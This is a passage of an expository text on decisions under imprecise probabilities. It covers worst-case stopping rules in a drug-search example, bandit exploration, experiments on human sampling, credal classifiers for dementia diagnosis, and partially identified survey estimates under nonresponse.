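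*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) studies how Wald's problem changes when the agent has a credal set and follows the worst-case rule. In one example, a biotech firm looks for proof that a new drug works. Proof can arrive only if the drug works, and nobody can predict when. Finding nothing is evidence that the drug doesn't work, but never proves it. The search costs a fixed amount per unit of time. The firm can stop at any moment and either launch the drug or abandon it, but it can't reverse that decision.

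Suppose, for example, that the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the drug works, proof arrives at an average rate of 1 per unit of time, so the chance that it hasn't arrived by time *t* is e⁻ᵗ. Each unit of time spent searching subtracts 0.1 from the decision's value.

### A firm with a single credence

Let *p* be a Bayesian firm's credence that the drug works. After searching for a time *t* without finding proof, Bayes' rule gives

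new odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × e⁻ᵗ

Suppose the firm is about to abandon the drug and considers searching a moment longer. Searching costs 0.1 per unit of time and finds proof at a rate of *p*, and proof would raise the payoff from 0 to 1. The extra search is therefore worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1. In general, the lower threshold is the cost of searching divided by the product of the arrival rate of proof and the gain from making the right decision about a drug that works.

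There is also an upper threshold, because a firm that is confident enough should launch the drug without waiting for proof. With these payoffs, the formulas of Auster and colleagues make the value of searching until the credence falls to 0.1

V(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × ln(9*p* / (1 − *p*))

Launching at once is worth *p*, which is higher than V(*p*) when *p* is above about 0.838. So the Bayesian firm abandons the drug at a credence of 0.1 or less, launches it at 0.838 or more, and searches in between.

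If the firm starts with a probability of 0.5 that the drug works, the odds have to fall from even to 1 to 9 before it gives up. This takes ln 9, or about 2.20, units of time. The plan is worth 0.79, compared with 0.5 for deciding immediately. If the drug works, the firm still has a one in nine chance of abandoning it.

### The feared error changes

Now suppose the firm's credal set includes every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 that the drug works. The firm updates each member of the set separately and follows the worst-case rule. At the start, it can expect the following from various plans, after subtracting the cost of searching.

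| When the firm gives up | Expected payoff if the drug works | Expected payoff if it doesn't | Lowest expected value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| At time 1 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| At time 2.10 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| At time 3.04 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

If the firm could commit to a plan at the start, it would choose to give up at 2.10. Its expected payoff would then be the same whether or not the drug works, so it wouldn't matter which probability in the set is right.

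But if there is still no proof at time 2.10, the range has fallen to 0.05–0.22. Abandoning the drug is then worth 0.95 if the probability is 0.05 and 0.78 if it is 0.22. Searching until time 3.04 is worth 0.89 and 0.83 respectively. Under the worst-case rule, the firm compares the lowest value of each option, 0.78 for abandoning and 0.83 for searching, so it breaks its plan and keeps searching. It gives up only when the top of the range, which started at 0.7, has fallen to 0.1. This takes ln 21, or about 3.04, units of time from the start.

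The plan changes because the firm at first fears wasting money on a long search if the drug is useless, but later fears that too short a search might lead it to abandon a good drug. At the start, a search lasting until 3.04 pays less if the drug doesn't work, so the member at 0.3 determines its lowest value. As time passes, there is less searching left to pay for, but also less time for proof to arrive. After time 0.94, less than 2.10 units of searching remain, and continuing until 3.04 pays less if the drug *does* work. From then on, the lowest value is determined by the member that began at 0.7, which also gives the latest stopping time.

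Auster and colleagues compare this to the sunk cost fallacy, since to an outsider the firm would seem unable to let go of a failing project. However, the firm ignores what it has already spent. The range of probabilities doesn't dilate either, because finding proof would settle the matter. An agent that follows the worst-case rule can therefore abandon a sensible plan even when the evidence is straightforward.

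### Giving up at random

A naive firm keeps making plans and breaking them until 3.04. A sophisticated firm foresees that it will search for longer than it initially wants to, and may try to prevent this by stopping early.

Just before time 0.94, the firm's probability that the drug works ranges from about 0.14 to 0.48. If the firm continues, it will search until 3.04, which at this point is worth 0.79 whether or not the drug works. Abandoning the drug now is better if the probability is 0.14, because it is then worth 0.86. But the worst case for definitely abandoning it is a probability of 0.48, where doing so is worth only 0.52. The firm can protect itself in both cases by leaving the decision partly to chance.

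Auster and colleagues show that the firm does so by giving up at a certain rate per unit of time. Let *V* be the value of continuing. Searching helps only if the drug works, in which case proof arrives at a rate of 1 and raises the payoff from *V* to 1. Giving up pays 1 more if the drug is useless than if it works. If the firm gives up at a rate of 1 − *V*, these two effects balance, and its expected payoff is the same whether or not the drug works.

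In the example, the firm searches without interruption until time 0.30. Between then and time 0.94, it gives up at a rate that falls from 0.24 to 0.21 per unit of time. If no proof arrives, its chance of giving up in this period is about 13.6%. If it is still searching at 0.94, it continues until 3.04 unless proof arrives. Without proof, a Bayesian firm that starts with a probability of 0.5 always stops at 2.20. A wider range of probabilities therefore lengthens the firm's maximum search and also makes it more likely to stop early.

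Randomising helps the firm very little. Judged at the start, it raises the firm's lowest expected value from 0.744 to 0.749, while a firm that could commit to a plan in advance would get 0.790. A budget that runs out at time 2.10 would help far more than randomising. Ye argued for sticking to the best plan when evidence is free, but the same policy would also serve this firm well.

The firm must also act on the result of the coin toss. If the result is to abandon the drug at time 0.94, the lowest value of abandoning it is 0.52, but the lowest value of continuing is 0.79. Auster and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the worst case can't depend on how the coin lands. If the firm instead considers the worst case separately for each outcome of the toss, it has no reason to toss a coin. They show that such a firm may still stop early if its range is wide enough, but it would do so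 at a fixed time. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, it would search until time 3.04.

For ranges centred on 0.5, the firm stops at random only if the range is wider than about 0.35 to 0.65. A firm with the vacuous range keeps it for as long as no proof arrives. An agent with that range would keep drawing marbles forever, but the drug firm gives up at a constant rate of 0.32 per unit of time. If the drug is useless, the firm searches for 3.2 units of time on average. A Bayesian firm with a well-founded credence of 0.05 would not search at all. Auster and colleagues prove more generally that greater ambiguity lengthens the average search when the drug is unlikely to work. The firm doesn't abandon a bad drug early because it never becomes confident that the drug is bad.

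These results depend on keeping every member of the set. The strict rule keeps only the members that predicted best, so after an instant without proof it would eliminate every member except the one that started at 0.3. The firm would then give up at 1.35.

### An agent that never changes its plan

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) also combines Wald's problem with the worst-case rule, but its agent keeps to its original plan unless something happens that it hadn't thought possible. Epstein and Ji want a theory that can guide a decision-maker, so they see no reason to recommend a rule that produces inconsistent plans and then advise the agent to plan around the choices its future selves will make.

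Enlarging the set of probability functions avoids inconsistency. The enlarged set contains every function that follows one member up to some moment and another member afterwards. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024) calls this operation "pasting" and says that consistent planning in models of this type requires the set to be closed under it.

The first unit of time in the search for proof illustrates what pasting adds. The member at 0.3 gives a 19% chance of finding proof in that time. The member at 0.7 gives the drug a 46% chance of working if no proof turns up. A pasted function that combines these two figures gives the drug a 56% chance of working overall, but it implies that a working drug has only a 34% chance of yielding proof in the first unit of time. The firm knows that the correct figure is 63%.

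The enlarged set therefore contains functions that contradict what the firm knows about its own tests. Epstein and Ji suggest that the set reflects the agent's reasoning about its future choices as well as the probabilities it considers possible. That description is fair, but it means the set no longer represents only the agent's beliefs about the drug.

Under this approach, the drug firm fears both errors at once. It uses the bottom of its range to judge how likely proof is to arrive in the next moment, and the top to judge how likely it is to be abandoning a good drug. It plans at the start to search until about 2.94, and does so. This is still much longer than the Bayesian's 2.20, so the firm tends to search for too long even when it plans consistently. Over the original range of 0.3 to 0.7, the plan's lowest expected value is 0.750, about the same as for random stopping.

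The two papers differ because Auster and colleagues keep the original set and let plans change, while Epstein and Ji change the set so that the plan stays the same. The kind of evidence doesn't explain the difference. Epstein and Ji's agent watches a noisy signal that gradually favours one answer, whereas the drug firm waits for a single breakthrough, but Auster and colleagues also solved their model with a gradual signal and again found long searches and random stopping. An agent that can stick to its plans needs neither solution, because it can keep the original set, choose the best plan at the start and give up at 2.10.

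Epstein and Ji also show that ambiguity can make an agent choose not to learn at all. In their version of Ellsberg's experiment, the agent can bet on a ball from an urn that is half red and half blue, or from a second urn that it knows only to be either 62.5% or 37.5% red. Before betting, it can watch a noisy signal of the second urn's mix, at a cost of 0.01 of the prize per unit of time.

| Range for "the unknown urn is mostly red" | What the agent does |
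|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | Watches for about 0.61 units of time on average, then bets on the unknown urn |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | The same, for very slightly longer |
| 0.475 to 0.525 | Doesn't watch, and bets on the known urn |

Their formulas imply that a Bayesian with any credence between about 0.45 and 0.55 would watch the signal. So watching is the better choice on every credence in the widest set in the table, yet the agent refuses. Under the worst-case rule, a weak signal wouldn't make the unknown urn look better than the known one, and a strong signal would take too long. The agent is also pessimistic about what it will learn. Once the signal begins to favour red, the agent relies on the prior that gives red the least chance, so it expects the signal to turn back towards blue.

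The agent doesn't lose much in this example, because even to a Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 the signal is worth only about 0.006 of the prize. But it is striking that unanimous support for gathering data isn't enough to make the agent gather it. In the example based on the Abbottabad raid, the worst-case rule required the agent to buy a pair of tests when the pair was worth more than its price under every member of the set. That agent used the original set and could commit itself to a plan, whereas Epstein and Ji's agent also considers the pasted functions, under which the evidence is less informative.

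By contrast, if every prior in the set favours stopping and taking the same action, Epstein and Ji's agent always does so. They state the same asymmetry between stopping and continuing for tests of two hypotheses in which there is no safe alternative like the known urn. When the payoffs are symmetric, however, their thresholds imply that the agent stops only if at least one prior already favours stopping. The safe bet therefore seems essential to the example.

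### Acting on the upper end of the range

Some rules for gathering data use the top of a range instead of the bottom. They are usually applied to the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An upper confidence bound rule uses each option's results so far to calculate a range for its chance of success, then chooses the option with the highest upper end. A rarely tried option has a wide range, so the rule tends to favour it. Further tries narrow the range, and the agent switches to another option if the upper end falls below that option's.

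*Shunning uncertainty* (Trautmann and Zeckhauser, 2013) gives an example much like the choice between the brown and green gambling boxes. Option A succeeds 60% of the time. Option B is equally likely to be a good option that succeeds 90% of the time or a bad one that succeeds 20% of the time, so its chance of success on a single try is 55%. An agent with one try should choose A. With two tries, it should start with B, stay with B after a success and switch to A after a failure. This gives 1.245 successes on average, compared with 1.2 for choosing A twice.

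Now suppose the probability that B is good ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of being exactly 0.5. B's chance of success on the first try then ranges from 0.41 to 0.69. Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses A, whether it has one try or two. If the agent instead goes by the upper end of the range, it chooses B, because 0.69 is more than A's 0.6. If B fails, the upper end of its chance of success drops to 0.36 and the agent switches to A.

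This choice should depend on how many tries remain. With nine or more, testing B once and keeping it only if it succeeds is better, under every member of the set, than always choosing A. Even an agent that follows the worst-case rule will then try B, provided it can stick to the plan. The upper-end rule encourages useful exploration when many tries remain, but it doesn't measure the value of exploring. In this simple form, it picks B even on the last try, when the result can't inform a later choice.

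It also fails if the range never narrows. If the probability that B is good has the vacuous range, B's upper end stays at 0.9 after any number of failures, so the agent never gives up on B. An agent using the worst-case rule never tries B in that situation, and neither agent can learn from experience.

Optimism doesn't always lead an agent to seek out the unknown either. In a bandit problem, an optimist tries the unfamiliar option because its highest expected value is high, but in the search for proof, an optimist can be just as hopeful about stopping. A drug firm that judged each plan by its highest expected value would give up at 1.35, long before the Bayesian firm. By then the lowest probability in its range would have fallen to 0.1, and according to that probability, abandoning the drug is very likely to be right.

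Epstein and Ji also point out that a bandit pays out while the agent is learning, whereas in Wald's problem the agent is paid only after it has stopped. They cite work by Caro and Das Gupta and by Li on bandit problems in which agents follow the worst-case rule, so agents can also use that rule when they choose repeatedly.

Another approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent gets and what it would have got had it known the truth. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) applies this to experiments that compare two treatments, in which the experimenter decides which treatment each new subject receives and when to stop. In the drug firm's case, the right decision is always worth 1, so this approach leads to the same policy as the worst-case plan, which is to give up at 2.10.

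The two criteria can differ greatly in other cases. With Ellsberg's three-colour urn, the worst-case rule made counting the marbles worthless, but an agent that minimises its largest regret would pay up to a sixth of the prize to count them before choosing between red and blue. Without counting, the best it can do is toss a coin between the two colours. If the other 60 marbles are all blue, it then wins half the time when it could have won two thirds of the time. Regret therefore supports the idea that ignorance is a reason to investigate better than the worst-case rule does.

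### How much people sample

Trautmann and Zeckhauser tested whether people notice that an unfamiliar option offers a chance to learn. In their first experiment, 31 of the 99 students made a single bet, choosing between a bag with five red and five black chips and a bag with ten chips in an unknown mix. They won €10 if they correctly predicted the colour of a chip drawn from their chosen bag. Only 23% chose the bag with the unknown mix.

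The other 68 students had to bet twice on the same bag, putting the first chip back before the second draw. The unknown bag is the better choice here because the first draw is a clue to its contents. With ten chips in the unknown bag, someone who bets on the colour that came up first wins the second bet 54.5% of the time. Yet only 39% of the 33 students in the ten-chip version chose the unknown bag. In a version with four chips in each bag, where the first draw reveals more, 29% of 35 students did. Of the 23 students who chose the unknown bag in either version, nine then bet against the colour they had just seen.

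Indeterminate probabilities can't justify these choices. The students had filled the unknown bag themselves, blindfolded, from a box with equal numbers of red and black chips, so they could assign a definite probability to every possible mix. The evidence supported a single probability function, under which the unknown bag was the better choice, though someone who dislikes ambiguity might still have felt uneasy about it.

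In another experiment, 47 students had to draw one chip from each bag before choosing, so they couldn't overlook the opportunity to learn. Only 36% chose the unknown bag. Of the 35 students who correctly predicted that it held more chips of the colour they had drawn, 23 still bet on the known bag. Some explained that a red chip proved only that the unknown bag held at least one red chip, while the known bag certainly held five. An agent that applied the worst-case rule to every mix its evidence hadn't ruled out would reason the same way, and would learn almost nothing from a single draw.

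People don't always undervalue information, though. Trautmann and Zeckhauser offered 43 students a choice between a €20 bet on a marble from a four-marble urn and a bet with a smaller prize, made after seeing one marble drawn. Seeing a marble first raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 62%, so a prize of €16.20 would make the two bets equally good.

| Smallest prize the student would accept with a sample | Share of students |
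|---|---|
| More than €18 (too reluctant to sample) | 19% |
| €14 to €18 (about right) | 47% |
| Less than €14 (too eager to sample) | 35% |

On average, the students in the last group would accept a prize of only €9.07. Even if the sample had made them certain of the answer, they would have done better with the €20 bet, which is worth €10 without a sample. More than half of this group then ignored the colour of the sampled marble or bet against it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser caution that the pricing procedure may have confused some participants.

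People did much better when a single draw revealed everything in the unknown bag. In the last experiment, that bag held either two red marbles or two black ones, so the first draw guaranteed a win on the second bet. Of 32 students, 75% chose the unknown bag. But when the same students then faced the four-chip version, only 31% did. Most of those who had understood the easy case didn't apply the idea when a draw gave only partial information.

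In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) studied people who could choose immediately or wait and gather more information. Participants gathered too much information when they needed only a little, and too little when they needed a lot. With experience, they came closer to the best strategy when information was relatively expensive.

This looks rather like the behaviour of the drug firm, which searches too long in some situations and stops too soon in others. Auster and colleagues also cite a survey by Barkley-Levenson and Fox in which indecisive people tended to be impulsive as well. But Descamps and colleagues explain their results by random errors in comparing the options, without using credal sets. Both explanations predict some long searches and some hasty decisions. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary how much people know about the probabilities while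 holding the cost and reliability of further evidence constant.

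## Diagnosing dementia: a classifier that names several answers

If a memory clinic can't tell which kind of dementia a patient has, it can test the patient further or collect more records of similar patients whose diagnosis is already known. More records will help if the clinic has too few of them, but much less if two diseases produce the same symptoms.

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled records to assign new cases to categories, such as diagnoses. An ordinary classifier returns one category per case. The naive credal classifier learns a credal set from the records and can return several. Following the maximality rule, it excludes a category only if some other category is more probable under every distribution in the set. Zaffalon (2001), in *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier*, showed how to learn this classifier from small or incomplete samples, using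 Walley's model for the bag of marbles.

### One patient by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic has records of 24 patients, and that a new patient has poor word recall and erratic attention.

| Diagnosis | Patients | With poor recall | With erratic attention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 12 | 9 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Dementia with Lewy bodies | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2.50 |
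| Vascular dementia | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The score for Alzheimer's disease is 12 × 9/12 × 4/12 = 3. This is how many of the 12 patients we would expect to have both results if the results were unrelated within each diagnosis. The classifier is called "naive" because it makes this assumption. The assumption is rarely exactly true, but it lets the classifier combine test results without having seen many patients with the same combination.

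The ordinary version, naive Bayes, also needs a prior, which acts like imaginary patients added to the data. With one imaginary patient spread evenly over the diagnoses and test results, naive Bayes gives Alzheimer's disease a probability of 51%, dementia with Lewy bodies 42% and vascular dementia 7%, so it returns Alzheimer's disease.

The credal classifier considers every way of adding the imaginary patient, including dividing it between diagnoses. These are the most favourable cases for each diagnosis:

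| Imaginary patient, with both test results | Score for Alzheimer's | Score for Lewy bodies | Score for vascular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has Alzheimer's disease | 3.85 | 2.50 | 0.33 |
| Has Lewy bodies | 3.00 | 3.43 | 0.33 |
| Has vascular dementia | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.86 |

Alzheimer's disease is the most probable diagnosis if the imaginary patient has Alzheimer's, but dementia with Lewy bodies is the most probable if the imaginary patient has that instead. Both are more probable than vascular dementia under every prior, but neither is more probable than the other under every prior, so the classifier returns both. *Classification with Imprecise Probability* (de Campos, Antonucci and Corani, 2010) calls such a case prior-dependent because the most probable diagnosis changes with the prior, which a classifier with only one prior can't detect.

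### Accuracy on the undecided cases

*Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini, 2003) applied the method to results from the Cognitive Drug Research system, the computerised set of cognitive tests that dementia researchers used most. Many of the results were missing. The classifier's predictions were up to 95% correct, and it separated Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies very effectively. *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening* (2001), by the same researchers, had described that distinction as on the frontier of dementia research.

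High accuracy doesn't show that the credal classifier is undecided about the right patients, since any classifier can look more accurate by returning several answers. A more direct test is to check an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the patients the credal one leaves undecided. If indecision is a sign of ignorance, the ordinary classifier should do much worse on those patients than on the rest.

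De Campos and colleagues report such a test on 4,500 images of textures such as wood and carpet, which fall into 24 classes.

| | Credal classifier decided | Credal classifier undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 95% | 5% |
| Naive Bayes correct | 94% | 56% |
| Credal answer includes the right class | 94% | 85% |
| Average number of classes returned | 1 | 2.4 |

Naive Bayes did not detect the problem. It gave its answer a probability above 90% for half of the undecided images. De Campos and colleagues report similar results on a standard collection of data sets, which Corani and Zaffalon (2008) studied with an extended version of the classifier in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*.

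A related method varies the prior over which features matter, instead of the prior over their frequencies. It averages the predictions of many naive Bayes models, each using different features, and gives more than one answer when the result depends on the models' starting weights. Across 31 data sets, it gave a single answer for 77% of cases. An ordinary average of the same models was right 86% of the time overall, but only 54% when the result depended on the starting weights.

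So indecision picks out cases on which an ordinary classifier is unreliable. However, the ordinary classifier's answers on those cases are still informative. They were right 56% of the time with 24 classes to choose from, whereas choosing at random from the textures named in each undecided answer would have been right at most 43% of the time, because every such answer named at least two.

### Needless indecision

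The clinic's program leaves some easy cases undecided. Suppose it also lists a fourth disease that none of the 24 patients had. Adding one imaginary patient with this disease and all of the new patient's test results gives the disease a score of 1. With two tests, Alzheimer's disease scores 3 and still beats it. Now suppose the clinic uses ten tests, and half of its Alzheimer's patients share each of the new patient's results. The score for Alzheimer's disease is then 12 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.01, so it no longer beats the fourth disease.

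Empty counts cause a similar problem. If one of the new patient's test results never appears among the recorded Alzheimer's patients, the lowest score for Alzheimer's disease is zero. Alzheimer's then can't beat any other diagnosis, however strongly the other nine results support it.

De Campos and colleagues found the effect in data on whether stored squash was still fit to eat. The credal classifier gave a single answer in only 32% of cases, and naive Bayes was almost as accurate on the other cases (64%) as on these (70%). Excluding the most extreme priors raised the share of single answers to 42%. Naive Bayes was then right on 80% of the single-answer cases and 56% of the others, so the credal classifier's indecision had become a much better sign that naive Bayes might be wrong.

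The remedy loses part of the appeal of Walley's model, because the smaller set of priors rules out some probabilities before there are any data, and which ones it rules out depends on how the categories are divided. The user must also judge how many priors to exclude. On two medical data sets, excluding more priors produced more single answers but made those answers less accurate.

One version of the classifier allows some test results to depend on each other, which is more realistic than treating them all as unrelated. This version was usually undecided more often than the naive one, because it had to estimate more frequencies from the same records and many of its counts were zero. How often a classifier is undecided therefore depends on the model as well as the records.

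Missing results are another source of indecision. Most classifiers ignore them, which is safe if a result is missing because a machine broke down, but not if patients with poor attention tend to give up halfway. The cautious alternative is to consider every way of filling in the gaps. De Campos and colleagues took 18 complete data sets and deleted 5% of the observations in half of each feature's categories. The classifier gave a single answer in 91% of cases when it ignored the gaps and 49% when it considered every way of filling them. Naive Bayes was right on 72% of the cases that became undecided, compared with 90% of the others, so the caution had some basis. But it was excessive, because the classifier also considered filling the gaps with values that could not have been deleted.

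### What an undecided answer is worth

Is it better to name 2.4 textures and include the right one 85% of the time, or to name one and be right 56% of the time? *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) starts from a game in which a betting house pays 1 for a correct answer but accepts only single answers. A classifier that returns *k* diagnoses must pick one, possibly at random. If it picks some more often than others, the house can assume that the right diagnosis is always the one picked least often, which would bring the average payoff below 1/*k*. Picking each with equal probability guarantees an average payoff of 1/*k* whenever the right diagnosis is among them.

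This gives the discounted accuracy, which is 1/*k* if the set contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is harsh on credal classifiers because it gives them the same score, on average, as guessing at random among their answers. An ordinary classifier that picks one of those answers scores higher if it does even slightly better than random guessing. By this measure, naive Bayes easily wins on the undecided textures.

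Zaffalon and colleagues think discounted accuracy leaves out how much scores vary between patients. They compare a physician who always lists every possible disease with one who names a single disease at random. With two equally common diseases, both score 0.5 on average. But the first physician gets 0.5 for every patient, while the second gets 1 for some and 0 for others, so anyone who dislikes risk will prefer the first.

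To allow for this, they apply a utility function *u* to the score *h* for each patient. Its average is approximately

E[*u*(*h*)] ≈ *u*(E[*h*]) + ½ *u*″(E[*h*]) × Var[*h*]

For a risk-averse person, *u*″ is negative, so variation in the scores lowers the result. The variance is 0 for the first physician and 0.25 for the second. More generally, under this approximation, a risk-averse person will prefer a credal classifier to an ordinary one with the same discounted accuracy if the credal one is sometimes undecided and its undecided answers are sometimes right.

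With two classes, an undecided answer always contains the right one, so a person only has to choose how much an undecided answer is worth on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The choice is a matter of taste. Zaffalon and colleagues suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.8 and use 0.65. With that value, the credal classifier scores higher than naive Bayes if naive Bayes is right less than 65% of the time on the cases the credal classifier leaves undecided.

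They tested this on a data set of 3,200 chess endgames, using small samples of it as training records.

| Training records | Credal classifier decided | Naive Bayes correct on undecided cases | Higher score if an undecided answer is worth 0.65 | Higher score if it is worth 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 59% | Credal | Credal |
| 20 | 29% | 64% | Credal | Naive Bayes |
| 50 | 60% | 62% | Credal | Naive Bayes |
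| 150 | 85% | 59% | Credal | Credal |

A difference of 0.05 in the value of an undecided answer is thus enough to change which classifier scores higher. The margins are small in any case. In another experiment with artificial data, the credal classifier was undecided on 20% of cases after 25 training records, and naive Bayes was right on 64% of those. With an undecided answer valued at 0.65, the credal classifier scored only about 0.2 percentage points higher overall.

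The preference for steady scores also fades when someone cares about the total over many cases. With the utility function log(1 + *x*), the physician who lists both diseases is ahead by 0.059 with one patient but by only about 0.005 with a hundred. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who can accept a loss on one trade if the day goes well overall. A hospital that counts only its total correct diagnoses resembles the trader, but a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't make up for a wrong one for another.

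*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to a wider range of classifiers, including credal, Bayesian and belief-function models, as well as ensembles of separately trained models. Its framework lets users set the trade-off between accuracy and precision, so the best model depends on the application, as it did for the chess endgames.

An undecided answer can also be valuable because it leads to a further test, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a scan can tell which of two diagnoses is right 90% of the time, and costs a tenth of the value of a correct diagnosis. An undecided answer that leads to a scan is then worth 0.8 of a correct diagnosis. That is 0.16 more than the answer from naive Bayes if it would have been right for 64% of such patients, but 0.14 less if it would have been right for 94%. In a clinic that can order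 further tests, this seems a better way to value indecision than risk aversion.

### Too few records, or patients who look alike

More records can remove the uncertainty that comes from the clinic having seen too few patients (called epistemic uncertainty in machine learning), but not the uncertainty that comes from patients with different diseases having the same test results (aleatoric uncertainty).

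The patient with poor recall and erratic attention illustrates both. With 24 records, the probability of Alzheimer's disease ranges from 0.44 to 0.58. Suppose the clinic collects ten times as many records and finds the same proportions. The range shrinks to about 0.51–0.52, while the ordinary classifier's probability stays at about 0.51. The credal classifier now returns Alzheimer's disease alone, but nearly half of the patients with these results still have another disease. Its single answer means that the choice of prior no longer affects the diagnosis, not that the diagnosis is probably right.

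Experiments also show that more training data leaves fewer cases undecided. In the artificial data, going from 25 to 100 training records reduced the undecided share from 20% to 4%. Naive Bayes was right on 64% of the undecided cases at first but only 54% at the end, barely better than tossing a coin. The cases still undecided after 100 records were mostly very close calls. With the textures, more records led to fewer undecided images and fewer candidate names for each of those.

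An ordinary classifier can also decline to answer, for example whenever its highest probability is below some threshold. De Campos and colleagues found that the share of cases it rejects this way hardly depends on the number of records. In a set of 4,600 emails, about half of those to which naive Bayes gave a probability below 55% were not prior-dependent, because the records were sufficient to settle which answer was more probable even though the probabilities were close. In a medical data set of 300 cases, every case with a probability below 75% was prior-dependent, and naive Bayes did little better than guessing on them. The credal classifier was also undecided about some cases on which naive Bayes was confident but unreliable.

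The credal classifier therefore gives a warning that naive Bayes's probabilities don't. But naive Bayes is a weak baseline because it is notoriously overconfident. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, it counts the evidence twice, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. A precise model with better probabilities would make fewer confident mistakes for the credal classifier to catch.

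A different test may reduce uncertainty that more records can't. Costa, Liloia and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Bayesian classification model for differential diagnosis* that Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia often look alike in the clinic, although they involve different changes in the brain. They use proteins and other markers in the blood to tell the two diseases apart. Likewise, the 90% scan would raise the chance of correctly diagnosing the patient with poor recall and erratic attention from 51% to about 85%, whereas the tenfold increase in records left it at 51% because the clinic was still using only its two original tests.

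A clinic can choose whom to scan without using a credal set. *Computerized decision support is an effective approach to select memory clinic patients* uses a precise classifier to pick patients for a scan that detects amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The classifier compares each patient's results with those of earlier patients and gives every diagnosis a single value between 0 and 1. Whether the clinic has many records or few, such a classifier can identify patients whose diagnosis is a close call, and a scan is often most useful for these patients.

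### Which records to collect

One version of the credal classifier adds more records when it returns several answers. For each new case, it first learns from the 25 most similar records. If it returns more than one answer, it adds the next 20, and it continues until it reaches a single answer or runs out of records. This is much like drawing marbles until the range no longer includes the break-even probability.

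The version that stops in this way had a higher discounted accuracy than the standard credal classifier on 19 of 36 data sets and a lower one on 6. De Campos and colleagues also trained naive Bayes on the records selected by this rule. It beat naive Bayes trained on all the records on 16 data sets and lost on 7. But similar records suit the naive assumption better, so learning from them may help however one decides when to stop. The comparison doesn't show that indecision is a better stopping signal than, for example, the number of records that worked best on earlier cases.

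Collecting new records raises a further problem, because some kinds of patients are more common than others. Suppose a clinic can pay to confirm one more diagnosis. It already has 100 confirmed diagnoses for a common pattern of test results, half of them Alzheimer's disease and half dementia with Lewy bodies, but only two for a rare pattern, one of each. An ordinary classifier gives Alzheimer's disease a probability of 1/2 for both patterns, and the credal classifier names both diseases for each. But with one imaginary patient, the credal classifier's range for the probability of Alzheimer's disease is 0.495–0.505 for the common pattern and 0.33–0.67 for the rare one.

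| | Common pattern | Rare pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct diagnosis now | 50% | 50% |
| Chance after one more record, under a uniform prior | 50.5% | 60% |
| Patients among the next 102 | 100 | 2 |
| Expected extra correct diagnoses | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The clinic does know less about the pattern with the wide range, and a new record of that pattern would improve each such patient's diagnosis far more. But the clinic would gain more than twice as much overall by confirming another diagnosis in a patient with the common pattern, because the small improvement would benefit fifty times as many patients.

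## Missing survey answers and distant effects: ranges that more data may not narrow

A pollster asks a random sample of adults whether they support a proposal. A fifth of them don't answer, and 60% of the others say yes. What share of all adults would say yes?

If none of the silent people support the proposal, the share is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If all of them do, it is 0.68. In general,

P(yes) = P(yes | answers) × P(answers) + P(yes | silent) × P(silent)

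The survey measures everything on the right except P(yes | silent), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The usual margin of sampling error around the 60% is about 3.4 percentage points with a sample of 1,000 and about 0.34 with 100,000. But the range for all adults stays at 0.48 to 0.68, because a fifth of the additional people won't answer either.

Economists call such a quantity partially identified. Unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it to a set of values, but not to a single one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows. Narrowing the set further requires better data or an assumption.

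A Bayesian can still give a single answer by adopting a prior for the silent people. If one pollster expects 20% of them to say yes and another expects 60%, their estimates for all adults are 0.52 and 0.60. These estimates will still be eight points apart after a million calls, unless the pollsters' priors link the opinions of the silent to those of the people who answer. With the bag of marbles, reasonable priors led to similar answers after enough draws, so choosing one did little harm. In the survey, the choice of prior keeps affecting the answer however many calls are made, which makes the survey a better argument for credal sets than the bag was. Even so, both pollsters can work out that more calls of the same kind would add almost nothing and that hearing from the silent people would help.

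### What narrows the range

Suppose the pollster persuades a quarter of the silent people to answer, and half of those say yes. The range shrinks to 0.505–0.655, which shows that, apart from sampling error, a majority supports the proposal. Ordinary calls could not have shown this, however many the pollster made.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a measure that combines sampling error with the worst possible bias from silence. If the pollster reports the midpoint of the range, the total margin of error is

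½ × √(*r*²/*N* + (1 − *r*)²)

where *r* is the response rate and *N* the number of people who answer.

| Response rate | People who answer | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 10.8 points |
| 80% | 800 | 10.1 points |
| 80% | Unlimited | 10.0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 800 | 5.2 points |

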